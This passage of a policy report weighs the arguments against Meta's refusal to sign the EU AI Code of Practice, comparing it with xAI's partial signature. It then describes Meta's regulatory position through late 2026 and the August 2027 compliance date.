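The best argument against Meta's refusal is that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta could have done the same, criticised the rest just as loudly, and gained an agreed method for complying with the part of the law that is hardest to interpret. It already had a safety framework and later carried out a long evaluation of Muse Spark, so the extra work would probably have been modest. It could also have joined the Signatory Taskforce and had its commitments count in its favour if the Commission ever fined it. Meta's maximum fine runs to billions of dollars, so even a small reduction in that risk would be worth a lot. Meta also needed an outside check on its claims more than most developers did, because it had admitted using special versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune.

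Meta's refusal to sign was defensible in July 2025 but has become harder to defend since. Meta now has a model on the EU market that probably poses systemic risk, Meta sells access to developers, and the Commission can impose fines. The copyright objection remains, but it applies to only one chapter of the Code.

Meta has so far faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no proceedings against it under these rules, and it was not publicly known whether Meta had received one of the August requests for information. Its models remain available in the EU. The next fixed date for Meta is 2 August 2027, when the Llama models must also comply.
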